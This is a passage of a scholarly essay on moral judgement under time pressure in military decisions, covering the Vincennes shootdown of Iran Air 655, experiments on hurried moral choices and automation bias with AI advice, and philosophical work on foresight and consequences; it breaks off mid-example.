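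The nearby frigate USS Sides tracked the same aircraft during the same minutes, and its captain, David Carlson, reached a different conclusion. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) reports that he judged it to be an airliner because it was climbing steadily, gave off none of an F-14's electronic signals and did not react when he locked on with his missile radar. The Department of Defense investigation records a slightly weaker judgement, that the aircraft was no threat, partly because its course would not take it close to the Sides. Carlson's task was easier, since he was not in a gun battle and the plane was not flying towards him. Even so, his judgement suggests that a few minutes were enough for an experienced officer to recognise the right pattern. According to Cox, he kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that the cruiser's more advanced radar gave its crew better information.

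The crew probably kept believing the aircraft was an F-14 more because of what they expected than because they were rushed. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark the year before, after the Stark's crew held fire. An F-14 was therefore a reasonable guess. But after making it, the crew addressed some of their warnings to an "Iranian F-14" or an "Iranian fighter", so an airline pilot who heard them would not have known they were meant for him.

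Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the errors probably made no difference. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an "assumed hostile" flying towards the ship, and the correct altitude would probably not have been decisive. On this view, a more accurate crew would probably have fired too, and the outcome owed more to the "assumed hostile" label and the position the ship was in. Crist thought that the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, in which case a glance at a console could have saved the airliner.

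Earlier choices, some of them Rogers's own, had shaped that position. The Navy sent the ship to the Gulf at short notice, so she missed two exercises designed for the region. Rogers had reorganised his air-defence team, leaving an inexperienced officer in a post that might otherwise have provided a second check. He had also taken the ship north at high speed after gunboats fired near his helicopter, and entered Iranian waters. Cox says this broke standing orders, but the investigation found that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly. Carlson, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, said of the cruiser that "an atmosphere of restraint was not her long suit". So the time scarcity was inherent for Rogers at 06:53, but some of his decisions earlier that morning had helped create it.

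Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers had acted prudently given what he had been told and how little time he had. Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by any American sailor, and said that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. Crowe gave Iran the principal responsibility. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the investigators still proposed a letter of censure for the air-defence officer, who had not adequately verified what he told the captain. The letter would not have gone on his record, which may be why Cox says that Fogarty recommended no discipline. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the letter, saying that after so much publicity no such letter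 could be non-punitive.

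## What experiments show about moral judgement under time pressure

Psychologists study how time pressure affects moral judgement by giving two groups the same choice, hurrying one of them and comparing the answers. No such comparison is possible for Captain Rogers's decision to fire on Iran Air 655, so we can't know whether he would still have fired if he had had an hour to decide. Most of the experiments use written dilemmas and volunteers who have never commanded anything, though a few recent ones gave military cadets and officers advice from AI on a screen. Overall, they suggest that hurry changes moral choices less than one might expect. But they test how people weigh consequences already described to them, which is only part of what an officer has to do.

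### Three explanations for the same answer

In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Psychologists call diverting it the *utilitarian* answer, because it leaves the fewest people dead, and refusing the *deontological* answer, because it keeps to a rule against killing. If fewer people divert the trolley when they have to answer quickly, they might give less weight to the number of deaths, hold more firmly to the rule, or just be reluctant to do anything. We can't tell which from this dilemma, because following the rule and doing nothing both mean leaving the trolley alone.

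The psychologist Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues designed the CNI model in 2017 to separate these explanations. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) illustrates it with four versions of a choice faced by a hospital director whose patient, a foreign student, has a contagious virus. In two versions, the only drug that stops the virus from spreading would kill the student, so a norm against killing forbids giving it to her. In the other two, she will die unless the director sends her home for treatment, which may spread the virus, so a norm of saving life requires action. Within each pair, the virus is either deadly to children and old people or gives them nothing worse than stomach cramps, so the benefits of acting exceed the costs in one version and fall short of them in the other.

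The model describes people's choices across all four versions with three probabilities:

- *C*, sensitivity to consequences, is the probability that a person acts when the benefits exceed the costs and otherwise does not.
- *N*, sensitivity to norms, is the probability that a person follows the norm, given that consequences did not settle the choice.
- *I*, preference for inaction, is the probability that a person does nothing, given that neither consequences nor norms settled the choice. A value of 0.5 means no preference either way.

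For an act that a norm prohibits, these give:

*P*(act, benefits exceed costs) = *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

*P*(act, costs exceed benefits) = (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

Both lines end with the same product, which is the share of people who acted even though neither the consequences nor the norm moved them. Subtracting the second line from the first therefore leaves *C*. For example, if *C* = 0.3, *N* = 0.4 and *I* = 0.5, the product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. Then 51% of people give the drug when the virus is deadly and 21% when it causes cramps, and the difference of 30 percentage points is *C*.

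The table starts from these invented figures and shows three changes that time pressure might cause. I chose the size of each change so that all three have the same effect on the first row, the only row that resembles the trolley dilemma.

| Share who act | Starting point | *C* falls to 0.2 | *N* rises to 0.6 | *I* rises to 0.67 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norm forbids it, benefits exceed costs | 51% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
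| Norm forbids it, costs exceed benefits | 21% | 24% | 14% | 14% |
| Norm requires it, benefits exceed costs | 79% | 76% | 86% | 72% |
| Norm requires it, costs exceed benefits | 49% | 56% | 56% | 42% |

A researcher who used only trolley-style dilemmas would see a fall from 51% to 44% in every case and couldn't tell what had caused it. The second row matters most for the use of force. When *C* falls, people become less willing to kill for a good reason but slightly more willing to kill without one, so giving less weight to consequences doesn't simply make them more cautious.

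### What hurry does to the answers

Kroneisen and Steghaus (2021), in *The influence of decision time on sensitivity for consequences, moral norms*, applied the model to time pressure. In their first experiment, with 199 people in Germany, time pressure lowered *C* but not *N* or *I*. Hurried people kept to the rules about as well as unhurried people but took less account of consequences. In a second experiment, they asked 168 people either to think carefully or to answer quickly and intuitively, and found no significant difference in *C*, *N* or *I*. A deadline may have an effect that a request to answer quickly does not, or the first result may have been partly due to chance.

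Experiments that did not use the CNI model disagree with one another. *Time and moral judgment* (Suter and Hertwig, 2011) compared University of Basel students who had at most 8 seconds to answer with others who had to deliberate for 3 minutes. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) tested a much larger group in Sweden, Austria and the United States, half of whom had to answer within 35 seconds while the other half had to wait at least that long. *Pulling the lever in a hurry* (Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues, 2024) compared a limit of 8 seconds with unlimited time.

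| Experiment | People | Kind of dilemma | Accepted the harm, hurried | Accepted the harm, unhurried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suter and Hertwig | 67 | Using force on one person as a means of saving others | 48% | 69% |
| Tinghög and colleagues | 1,102 | Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley | 25% | 15% |
| | | Diverting the trolley with a switch | 66% | 59% |
| | | Average of four dilemmas | 48.6% | 45.3% |
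| Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues | 53 | Like the footbridge | 22% | 22% |
| | | Like the switch | 71% | 68% |

Suter and Hertwig found that time pressure had a large effect, but only in dilemmas where someone has to use physical force against an innocent person as a means to an end, such as throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat. In their other dilemmas, it made no significant difference. They got a similar result from 80 more students when they merely told one group to answer quickly and another to take their time. They explained it with Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, in which people first react emotionally against harming someone and need time to override that reaction by weighing costs and benefits.

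The footbridge dilemma belongs to the same category, but there Tinghög and colleagues found the opposite. Hurried people were more willing to push the man. Random guessing, which pulls any figure towards 50%, would explain this result but not the one for the switch dilemma, where hurry moved the answers further from 50%. In the lifeboat dilemma, hurried people were somewhat less willing to throw someone overboard (46% against 51%). The average over all four dilemmas hardly changed, and the difference was not statistically significant.

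I put more weight on Tinghög and colleagues than on the other two, because their sample was large enough to detect quite a small effect. Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues had 25 people in the hurried group, so they could have missed a small or moderate effect. Even so, an effect that reverses from one dilemma to the next doesn't support a general rule that hurry makes people more or less utilitarian.

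Gawronski and Ng pooled the CNI studies that bear on *cognitive reflection*, meaning how much people think before they answer. More reflection was associated with slightly higher *C* (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly higher *N* (0.12), but was unrelated to *I*. Both correlations are tiny, accounting for about 0.7% and 1.4% of the differences between people. They don't directly estimate the effect of time pressure, because the pool also includes personality tests and experiments in which people had to do a second mental task at the same time. Two of those experiments raised *I* without changing *C* or *N*, so mental overload may make people hold back in situations where time pressure alone would not.

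The question researchers asked made more difference than reflection did. According to the same review, people are less sensitive to norms and more reluctant to act when asked "would you do it?" than when asked "is it acceptable?". This may be one reason why Suter and Hertwig, who asked whether the act was right, got different results from Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues, who asked people to choose. What people think about also seems to matter. In three British studies in the review, people who looked for reasons for their choice became more sensitive to norms, however long they took.

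### Consequences that somebody else has foreseen

Hardly anyone in these experiments had to hurry to understand the situation. Suter and Hertwig's students spent about 27 seconds reading each dilemma before the 8-second time limit began, and then usually answered in under 3 seconds. Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues also let people read the scenario at their own pace and timed only the screen that proposed an action. Tinghög and colleagues apparently included reading time in their 35-second limit. Their switch dilemma has about 113 words, which takes 27 seconds to read at the speed used earlier for the ship's officer, so their participants also had about 8 seconds left to answer.

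The dilemmas tell participants what the consequences will be. The text states that the drug will kill the student, and the participant only has to decide how much that counts. *C* therefore measures whether people take account of consequences they already know about, not whether they would have foreseen them. An officer facing a fast missile, by contrast, spends most of her time finding out what is on the radar, and nobody tells her that the aircraft is an airliner with 290 people on board.

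This limits how much the null results can reassure us. They suggest that someone who already knows what an attack will do can often weigh the consequences within seconds. That fits the evidence on recognition-primed decisions in "How experienced officers foresee consequences in seconds", but it doesn't show whether a hurried person would have thought of those consequences unprompted. The positive result should worry us more than its size suggests. If a deadline can make people neglect consequences that are printed in front of them, it may well make them even more likely to neglect consequences they have to imagine.

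Suter and Hertwig also ran a smaller test in which they distracted 34 people for 3 minutes and then asked for an intuitive answer. These people accepted the harm in 69% of the high-conflict dilemmas, the same rate as those who had spent the 3 minutes deliberating. So the passage of time may have mattered rather than conscious thought. But one condition with so few people can't establish that, and some of them may have kept thinking about the dilemma despite the distraction.

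It is also unclear how well answers on a screen predict what people do when someone will really get hurt. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets tested this in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018) by telling participants that five mice would get an electric shock unless the participant pressed a button to shock a single mouse instead. (No mouse received a shock.) People's answers to written dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button. The experiment did not put people under time pressure, but its result is a reason not to treat a percentage from a trolley study as a forecast of how often a gunner will fire.

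Experiments in which a choice affects another player get a little closer to real stakes. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or take advantage of the other, and then let people punish their partners. Under time pressure, people made less use of what the researchers call moral punishment, which serves to promote cooperation, and more use of antisocial punishment, which falls on partners who did cooperate. They were also more inclined to punish regardless of what had happened in the game. Hurry thus made people's use of a sanction less discriminating, though losing points in a game is nothing like being bombed. A trolley dilemma could not have revealed this, because it doesn't involve judging what anyone deserves.

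### The dispute over the CNI model

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin doubt that the model measures what its labels suggest. In two of the four versions, the norm and the consequences favour the same choice. For example, both count against killing the student to spare other people stomach cramps, yet a fair number of participants in such studies choose that kind of option. The model treats these answers as evidence of how much people prefer acting or not acting, but Baron and Goodwin suspect that many of these participants understood the scenario differently from the researchers.

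Their other main objection is that the norms in the two halves of the design are not equally strong. A duty to save someone is usually weaker than a prohibition on killing. In several scenarios, acting also means overruling a colleague or a superior, which adds consequences such as undermining that person's authority. Soldiers would presumably feel this more than students do.

Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, replied that the model only describes how choices change when the scenario changes, not what people are thinking, so a strange answer to one version is not a problem as long as changing the norm or the consequences still shifts answers in the expected direction. They checked the six original scenarios and found one, about an abduction, in which changing the norm did not shift answers as expected. They recommended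 dropping it, and their earlier findings barely changed without it.

This reply deals better with the strange answers than with the unequal norms. The model assumes a single value of *N* for both prohibitions and duties, and a single value of *C* for all four versions. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, in *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, tested this assumption by letting 486 people skip a scenario, which provided enough extra data to estimate the values separately. Neither *C* nor *N* stayed constant, and a second experiment gave the same result. Gawronski and Ng have since accepted that the worry "seems justified" and are working on a different statistical method.

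The dispute affects how we should read Kroneisen and Steghaus's result. Suppose a deadline makes one person in five skim the text and answer at random. The 51% and 21% in the example above become 51% and 27%, so the model gives a *C* of 0.24 instead of 0.30, although nobody has changed their mind about how much consequences matter. Random answers would also lower *N*, from 0.40 to about 0.29, and Kroneisen and Steghaus found no such fall. But if hurried readers missed only the phrase that says whether the virus kills people or gives them cramps, only *C* would fall. The experiment would then show that people in a hurry overlook details, which is a problem in an operations room but isn't a change in their moral judgement.

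### Hurried people with machine advice

Research on automation gives a more direct reason to worry about hurried decisions. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence against it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some people in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These people missed events that the aid did not flag, and some followed its recommendations even when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted them. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

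*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes two later experiments that added time limits. Rieger and Manzey (2022) had people inspect X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. The shorter time made them less accurate whether or not they had a decision aid, and those with an aid agreed with many of its mistakes. Tatasciore and Loft (2024) asked people to choose the best unmanned vehicle for a mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice. People caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds instead of 25.

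Both tasks had a right answer that people could find by looking. This makes them a fair model of verification, such as checking whether a truck is a rocket launcher, and the results suggest that verification gets worse when time is short. The results don't show what happens when the facts are clear and the difficulty is moral.

Holbrook and colleagues studied simulated decisions to shoot in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). People saw a rapid series of images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave an opinion, which was in fact random. When it disagreed, people usually reversed their decision, which made them much less accurate than they had been alone. The images had already gone, so they had little information, and deferring to a second opinion is reasonable when one is unsure. But they had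 no evidence that the robot was accurate, so they were wrong to trust it.

Salatino and colleagues combined time pressure, AI advice, moral conflict and military participants in one experiment. They recruited 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators, who repeatedly had to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some trials and clearly wrong in others. In the "moral" trials, attacking might harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back might endanger allied troops. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide, with or without a recommendation from an AI. They then saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt for the decision.

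Participants attacked in 96% of the clearly justified trials, 2% of the clearly wrong ones and 60% of the moral ones. The type of trial is the only factor Salatino and colleagues report as affecting these rates. They had expected hurried people to rely more on the AI, and in their discussion they still suggest that time pressure may lead to over-reliance. Their results don't support this, but don't rule it out either, because people could follow more bad advice without changing the attack rate if the advice erred in both directions. Settling the question would require knowing how often people accepted wrong recommendations.

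A later preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, reports a similar experiment that did look at this, because some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Cadets and officers were more likely to make a wrong and morally questionable choice when the AI had recommended it, which suggests automation bias even among people with military training and even when the error was plain. The experiment found no sign that time pressure made this bias worse, and time pressure alone did not significantly change their decisions either.

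That conflicts with Tatasciore and Loft's result, and the difference between the tasks may explain why. An obviously wrong suggestion takes little time to recognise, so 4 seconds may serve as well as 15. Someone who accepts it anyway has enough time to reject it but fails to use it. When an error can only be found by comparing several figures, a shorter window leaves too little time to compare them. If this is right, a longer window would help operators catch subtle errors but might do little about blatant ones. This explanation remains a guess, because no experiment described here has tested subtle and blatant errors side by side.

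According to the preprint's supplement, the researchers chose the moral scenarios by having five officers rate 128 situations, of which 55 were found morally demanding. Five other officers then said whether they would attack in each of those 55, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one would. Across those 15, the officers chose to attack only 20% of the time, so exactly one of the five must have voted to attack in each. Salatino and colleagues used the same numbers and types of trials, and if they also used these scenarios, their participants attacked three times as often as the officers. That gap is far larger than any effect of time pressure in these studies, but we can't say what caused it, since the officers were rating situations for a pre-test and the participants were playing a game.

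The drone task is also easier to hurry through than a real strike decision. Each participant made up to 180 decisions, all built from the same few factors, and could look over the scenario before the AI's advice appeared. After an hour, a participant might well have a personal rule that takes a second to apply, such as never attacking when the risk to civilians is high. An analyst who approves targets all day may develop such rules too, and in that respect the experiment is realistic. But it leaves out the fear, the fatigue, the commander waiting for an answer, and the knowledge that the people in the picture are real. A screen task can show that a deadline or a piece of advice shifts choices under controlled conditions, but if it finds no effect, that is much weaker evidence that there would be none in a war.

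### Feeling less responsible

Salatino and colleagues' clearest results concern felt responsibility, which participants rated from −100 ("not at all responsible") to 100 ("fully responsible").

| Average rating | | | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI advice | Without: 75.2 | With: 69.1 | −6.1 |
| Time to decide, all trials | 15 seconds: 73.3 | 4 seconds: 70.8 | −2.4 |
| Time to decide, moral trials only | 15 seconds: 73.8 | 4 seconds: 70.3 | −3.5 |

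These differences are statistically significant but small. On a 200-point scale, AI advice moved the average by about 3% of the range and time pressure by about 1%. People who had 4 seconds and AI advice still rated themselves much closer to "fully responsible" than to the midpoint. This gives little support to Günther Anders's prediction that people would gladly hand their responsibility over to computers, at least among Belgian cadets who knew that researchers were recording their answers.

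We also can't tell from the ratings whether the participants *were* less responsible. As defined earlier, responsibility depends on what they knew or should have known and on whether they could have chosen differently. Both groups could press the same two buttons, but a person with 4 seconds had less chance to notice a risk to civilians. A slightly lower rating might therefore be an accurate judgement of their own position, or it might equally be an excuse. To find out, researchers would have to compare the ratings with an independent measure of how much each person could have foreseen, which these experiments didn't have.

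The AI's effect is also ambiguous. Someone who follows advice from a system with a good record has a reason for the decision that someone acting alone lacks, and may deserve less blame if it turns out badly. But the advice doesn't reduce what they can see for themselves. In *Split-Second Decisions*, participants again felt less responsible with AI support, especially under high time pressure, but they seemed to adjust how responsible they felt when the AI's recommendation was wrong. Perhaps they recognised that when the machine was obviously mistaken, the decision was theirs again. That would be a sensible reaction, but some of them still followed the wrong recommendation.

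A drop in felt responsibility could still matter if it made people less careful. An operator who feels that the software has made the decision may see less point in checking it. Salatino and colleagues raise this concern, but in their experiment people felt less responsible with AI advice and under time pressure without any reported change in how often they attacked. Attack rates don't measure how carefully people checked the advice. A better test would track where people look during those 4 seconds, and whether they look at the civilians before or after reading the recommendation.

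## How the time horizon decides which consequences are counted

Someone planning a real attack has to work out for herself who might die, whereas volunteers in trolley experiments are told on screen. How many victims she thinks of depends on her time horizon, meaning how far ahead she looks. A short decision window tends to shorten that horizon, because some consequences take much longer to find out about than others.

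A camera above the target shows the people in the street, and a table gives the radius of the blast. To learn that the same bomb would cut off a hospital's water, the person deciding on the strike would have to ask somebody who isn't in the room. Nobody could tell her how many people the enemy will recruit at the funerals, or whether the strike will make peace harder to reach. So a hurried person will probably count what is immediate, local and easy to put a number on, and miss the rest. This is an inference from how long it takes to find things out, not an experimental result. It is consistent with the nearest laboratory finding, that a deadline made people take less account of consequences printed in front of them.

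### One strike with three deadlines

In an invented example, software flags a two-storey house as an ammunition store for a rocket unit. Two people are walking past, and a family of six lives next door. A water main under the street supplies a hospital and 40,000 people.

| Time | What an officer can check | What she can then foresee | What it could change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | The label, the live picture, the radius of the blast | The house collapses and kills the two passers-by | She waits for them to pass, or refuses because the picture doesn't fit the label |
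| 20 minutes | The list of protected sites, who comes and goes, the effects of other bombs | The ammunition explodes and kills the family next door | She picks a smaller bomb, or an hour when the family is out |
| Two days | The street's routine, the water company's maps, the hospital's reserves, the advice of people who know the town | The crater cuts the main, and repairs take ten days | She attacks the ammunition on the road instead, arranges water tankers, or calls off the strike |

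If the lack of clean water causes one extra death a day for every 20,000 people, the broken main kills 20 people in ten days. An unchanged strike then kills 28 people in total. Suppose the rockets would kill 15 people if the officer left them alone. The strike looks justified if she has 20 seconds to count the deaths it would cause (2 against 15) or 20 minutes (8 against 15), but not if she has two days (28 against 15).

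More time can also strengthen the case for attacking. The officer might learn that the family fled last week, or that the water main has been dry for months.

Taking the two days isn't always right. If there is a 30% chance that the unit fires its rockets in the meantime, waiting leads to 4.5 deaths on average. The officer doesn't know about the water main, so she can only guess how likely a search is to find something like it. If one house in ten stands over something whose destruction would kill 20 people, a thorough search saves only 2 lives on average, so she shouldn't wait. But if someone has already put the water company's maps into her system, the same check takes seconds and adds almost no risk. How much she can foresee in a short time therefore depends heavily on what other people prepared beforehand.

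### Harm that is hard to count

Even after two days, the officer would have no figures for some consequences. The dead family's cousins may join the rocket unit. The enemy may cite the broken water main to justify attacking a waterworks, and negotiators may find a year later that nobody in the town will accept a ceasefire. The officer has time to think of all this but can't record it on a form that only has space for expected deaths.

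In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), Elke Schwarz argues that computational reasoning has recast ethics as an "algorithmic puzzle" with fixed options, variables to adjust and an answer to find quickly. Her model of such a puzzle is the trolley problem, and she sees a clear resemblance to it in military estimates of collateral damage. In her view, this way of thinking turns the people under the bomb into data points and the officer into a component that processes them. It also directs attention to problems that have solutions. She writes that the ethics of war can't consist of "counting only the dead", because it includes how people want to live with one another and whether peace is possible once the fighting ends.

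Schwarz is right about the cousins and the ceasefire. The water main is a harder case for her, because counting reveals those 20 deaths. An officer who relied on her sense of the people in front of her would feel the loss of the two passers-by and might never think of a dialysis patient across town. The danger is in treating the total as complete. Schwarz also calls AI's emphasis on speed "utterly incompatible" with ethical deliberation, but one of her examples suggests that the problem can arise without haste. The strategists who worked out nuclear deterrence had years to think, and by her account they still reduced the possible end of civilisation to a problem of expected utility.

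### Options that never reach the officer

So far the officer has been able to choose what to do about the house. Eli Talbert's *The Triage Trap* (2026) describes how software can remove most of that choice before she looks at the screen. Talbert, an American reserve officer and data scientist, uses the term *triage trap* for a workflow in which the system determines which options a commander sees. It might show her one house and two buttons, approve and reject, and leave out the better plan of watching the road and hitting the ammunition in transit.

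Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, in which people can see the evidence they neglect. In Iraq in 2003, for example, Patriot missile crews trusted the system's classification over contrary human observations, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. In the triage trap, the officer never sees the alternatives. Telling her to be more sceptical of the machine doesn't help much, because she can doubt the label on the house without thinking of the road. More time may not help either, because if she has two days and a single option, she may just study that option more thoroughly.

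His evidence is thin, as he partly admits. In a training exercise, software that monitored a hotel's cameras lost a role-player who left by a side exit with his head down, because it gave the camera there a low priority. Only when another sensor suggested he had gone did an analyst rewind the footage and recognise his uneven walk. The example shows that such failures can happen, but we can't tell from it how common they are.

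Talbert's commander who weighs alternatives is also a little idealised. Klein's fire commanders seldom compared options, so experience also narrows the choice. But an experienced officer has some idea of what she has ruled out, and another officer may have ruled out something different, whereas units that all use the same software may all miss the road.

### Virilio, Anders and Jonas

Three twentieth-century thinkers worried about shrinking foresight long before this software existed. The French urbanist Paul Virilio made the broadest claim. *Speed and Politics* (1977) argued that distance had once protected people by giving them time to respond, and that fast weapons were removing the time for political decisions. His main evidence was nuclear warning time, which he put at 15 minutes in 1962, when Soviet missiles in Cuba threatened to cut it to 30 seconds for the Americans. By 1972 he put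 it at ten minutes for ballistic missiles and two for satellite weapons. If it fell below one minute, he thought, heads of state would lose the power to reflect, and computer programs would decide whether to go to war.

The figure of 30 seconds makes sense only if radar detected the missile very late. To fly the 1,800 km from Cuba to Washington in that time, a missile would have to travel at 60 km per second, more than five times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. The Cuban case also counts against Virilio because Kennedy and his advisers spent 13 days deciding what to do about the missiles. The weapons shortened the time for answering an attack, but not the time for discussing whether to tolerate them. Virilio's other example is the hot line between Washington and Moscow, in which he saw a president reduced to a test pilot with very little room for error. But the example shows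 equally well that fast communication can prevent a hasty mistake. During the Six-Day War in 1967, the Americans used the hot line to explain why aircraft from one of their carriers had changed course, which reassured Moscow.

In *The Kosovo War Took Place In Orbital Space*, an interview with Armitage published in 2000, Virilio said that a piece of software, and no longer a Caesar or a Napoleon, decided the fate of a war. His example was FalconView, a mapping program that had helped destroy bridges. But helping a pilot find a bridge is very different from deciding to destroy it. In *Virilio, War, and Technology*, Douglas Kellner objects that Virilio treats military technology as the force that drives history and sees almost nothing in technology beyond its military side. Armitage is more sympathetic, but in *Beyond Postmodernism?* he finds it debatable whether much is gained by asking if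 Virilio's claims are true, since he sees them as ethical and emotional responses to technology. If so, they can't support the pessimistic argument, which needs a claim that could turn out false, such as that leaders with less warning consult fewer people and consider fewer distant effects. Historians could check that claim against the records of actual crises.

Günther Anders worried more about scale than speed. His *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957) describes a growing gap between what people can make and what they can imagine. We can repent of killing one person, he wrote, and perhaps imagine ten deaths, yet destroying a hundred thousand people presents no difficulty. These numbers are rhetorical. He argued that imagination and feeling normally hold people back but fail when the deed is large enough. Extra time alone would not fix this, because an officer could look at "20 deaths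 from lack of water" for two days and feel nothing.

Anders therefore asked people to train their imaginations and to "widen your sense of time". He argued that once we know our actions reach into the distant future, carrying on as if we didn't is criminal negligence. Jason Dawsey's *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (2026) criticises him for blaming a general human weakness and losing sight of who holds power. The criticism matters for targeting too, because the colonel's deadline may do more harm than the officer's poor imagination.

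Hans Jonas's *Technology and Responsibility* (1973) argues that the gap between our power and our foresight makes knowledge a duty. In older ethics, it says, people had obligations to their contemporaries, and nobody blamed them for the unintended later effects of a well-considered act. They needed little foresight because their actions had a short reach. The effects of modern technology spread, accumulate and can't be undone, so our knowledge has to match the scale of what we can do. Applied to the strike, this means that if a bomb can affect a hospital by damaging a water pipe, somebody has to consider that effect.

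Jonas acknowledged that people's ability to predict falls behind their power to act, so nobody can fully meet this duty. He answered that people should have the humility to recognise their ignorance and restrain themselves accordingly. This works better for the ammunition store than for a missile closing on a ship, where restraint may also lead to deaths. Jonas was writing mainly about the natural environment and biomedicine, and he addressed his new imperative to public policy rather than to private conduct. In war, it would fall mostly on the governments and staffs that build and deploy these systems, and much less on an officer with 20 seconds to decide.

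### Long deliberation with terrible results

History offers little evidence that slower decisions are generally more humane. The Nazi officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews were not short of time, and they foresaw exactly what they were bringing about. The American committee that discussed targets for the atomic bomb in the spring of 1945 had weeks, and it considered effects well beyond the blast. Its members wanted the first use to be spectacular enough for the world to recognise the weapon's importance, so their longer time horizon gave them another reason to destroy a city.

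These cases show that time and foresight don't make people care about the right things, which is a reason not to judge a targeting process only by how long it takes. Hurry can still do harm, because an officer who cares about the hospital needs time to find out about the pipe.

### Consequences that nobody could foresee

Distant consequences may remain unknown however long anyone thinks. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we don't know most of what our actions will cause, so we can't use consequences to decide what to do. If he is right, the officer with two days to decide is hardly better off than the officer with 20 seconds.

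Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* explains why the effects of an act don't fade over time like ripples on a pond. Helping an old lady across the road delays her and everyone she meets by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds changes which child. That child's life, and the lives of its descendants, are then consequences of the help. A bomb that closes a street has the same kind of effect on a larger scale.

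The unforeseen effects of an officer's decision don't cancel out. Greaves models them as a random walk, in which each later effect is equally likely to make the world better or worse by one unit. The expected distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects, from about 8 units after 100 effects to about 80 after 10,000. The unforeseen total may therefore well outweigh the effects the officer foresaw.

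But Greaves argues that this shouldn't affect the decision. The officer has no more reason to think that striking will lead to the better set of unknown children than that holding fire will. If she treats the two possibilities as equally likely, they add nothing to the expected value of either choice, so the decision depends on the foreseeable effects. Lenman objects that this rule of indifference can contradict itself. If we know only that a book's cover has one colour, the rule makes the chance that it is red one half if we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one in ten if we divide them into ten colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted rule fails, but thinks indifference is much less of a problem in cases like this one than Lenman supposes.

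Her reply doesn't cover what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. The strike's effect on recruitment is probably like this. It may frighten some young men away from the rocket unit and drive others into it, and the officer may not be able to tell which group is larger even after two more days of thought. Joanna Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) helps somewhat by arguing on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to turn out better, even when we can't trace the results of a single act. Sparing hospitals' water supplies seems likely to be one of those patterns. The water main was also on a map, so an officer who never asked about it can't defend herself by saying that the distant future is unknowable.

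### A machine's prediction and a person's anticipation

If the map is in the system, software can find the water main faster than any person. Within a second, it could calculate the crater, trace the pipes and display "hospital without water, 80% likely". It could also show which hours are safest for the family next door. This would give an officer with 20 seconds to decide a longer time horizon than she could reach alone. Talbert agrees that AI can improve judgement when it draws people's attention to the right cues, and says that the US Air Force has tested targeting tools that work this way.

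A prediction of this kind is an estimate of what will happen. *Moral anticipation* requires a person to expect the result and to treat it as a reason for or against what she is about to do. If the officer sees "80%" and approves the strike by habit, as she approved the last 50, nobody has anticipated the result in this sense, even though the system predicted it. A rough test is whether she would have decided differently if the display had shown 8%, and whether she could explain what the figure means for the patients.

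The software helps an officer see further ahead, but it can also narrow her view because it covers only the kinds of harm that somebody chose to model. If she sees no warning, she may assume there is nothing to warn about. If the display has a line for water but none for recruitment, she may be even more likely to forget recruitment than if the screen were blank.

Still, a prediction on the screen changes what the officer should have known. Without it, she could fairly say that 20 seconds gave her no chance to learn about the pipe, but if she has seen the warning, she needs a reason for having gone ahead. If a superior had switched the warning off to speed up approvals, he, rather than the officer, would have to explain why she didn't know.

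## Foreseeing consequences when the other side also reacts at machine speed

Unlike a water main, which stays where the map shows it, an enemy's warning software may react to an officer's decision. The enemy keeps the software's rules secret, and those rules may depend on what the software predicts her side will do next. She can therefore fail to foresee the consequences of her decision even when she has plenty of time, because the enemy has the information she needs.

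### How a precaution comes to look like a threat

Here is how two states that both want peace, North and South, could alarm each other:

1. North's software notices more trucks than usual near the border and puts the chance of an attack at 10%. The trucks are there for an exercise.
2. As a precaution, North fuels its aircraft.
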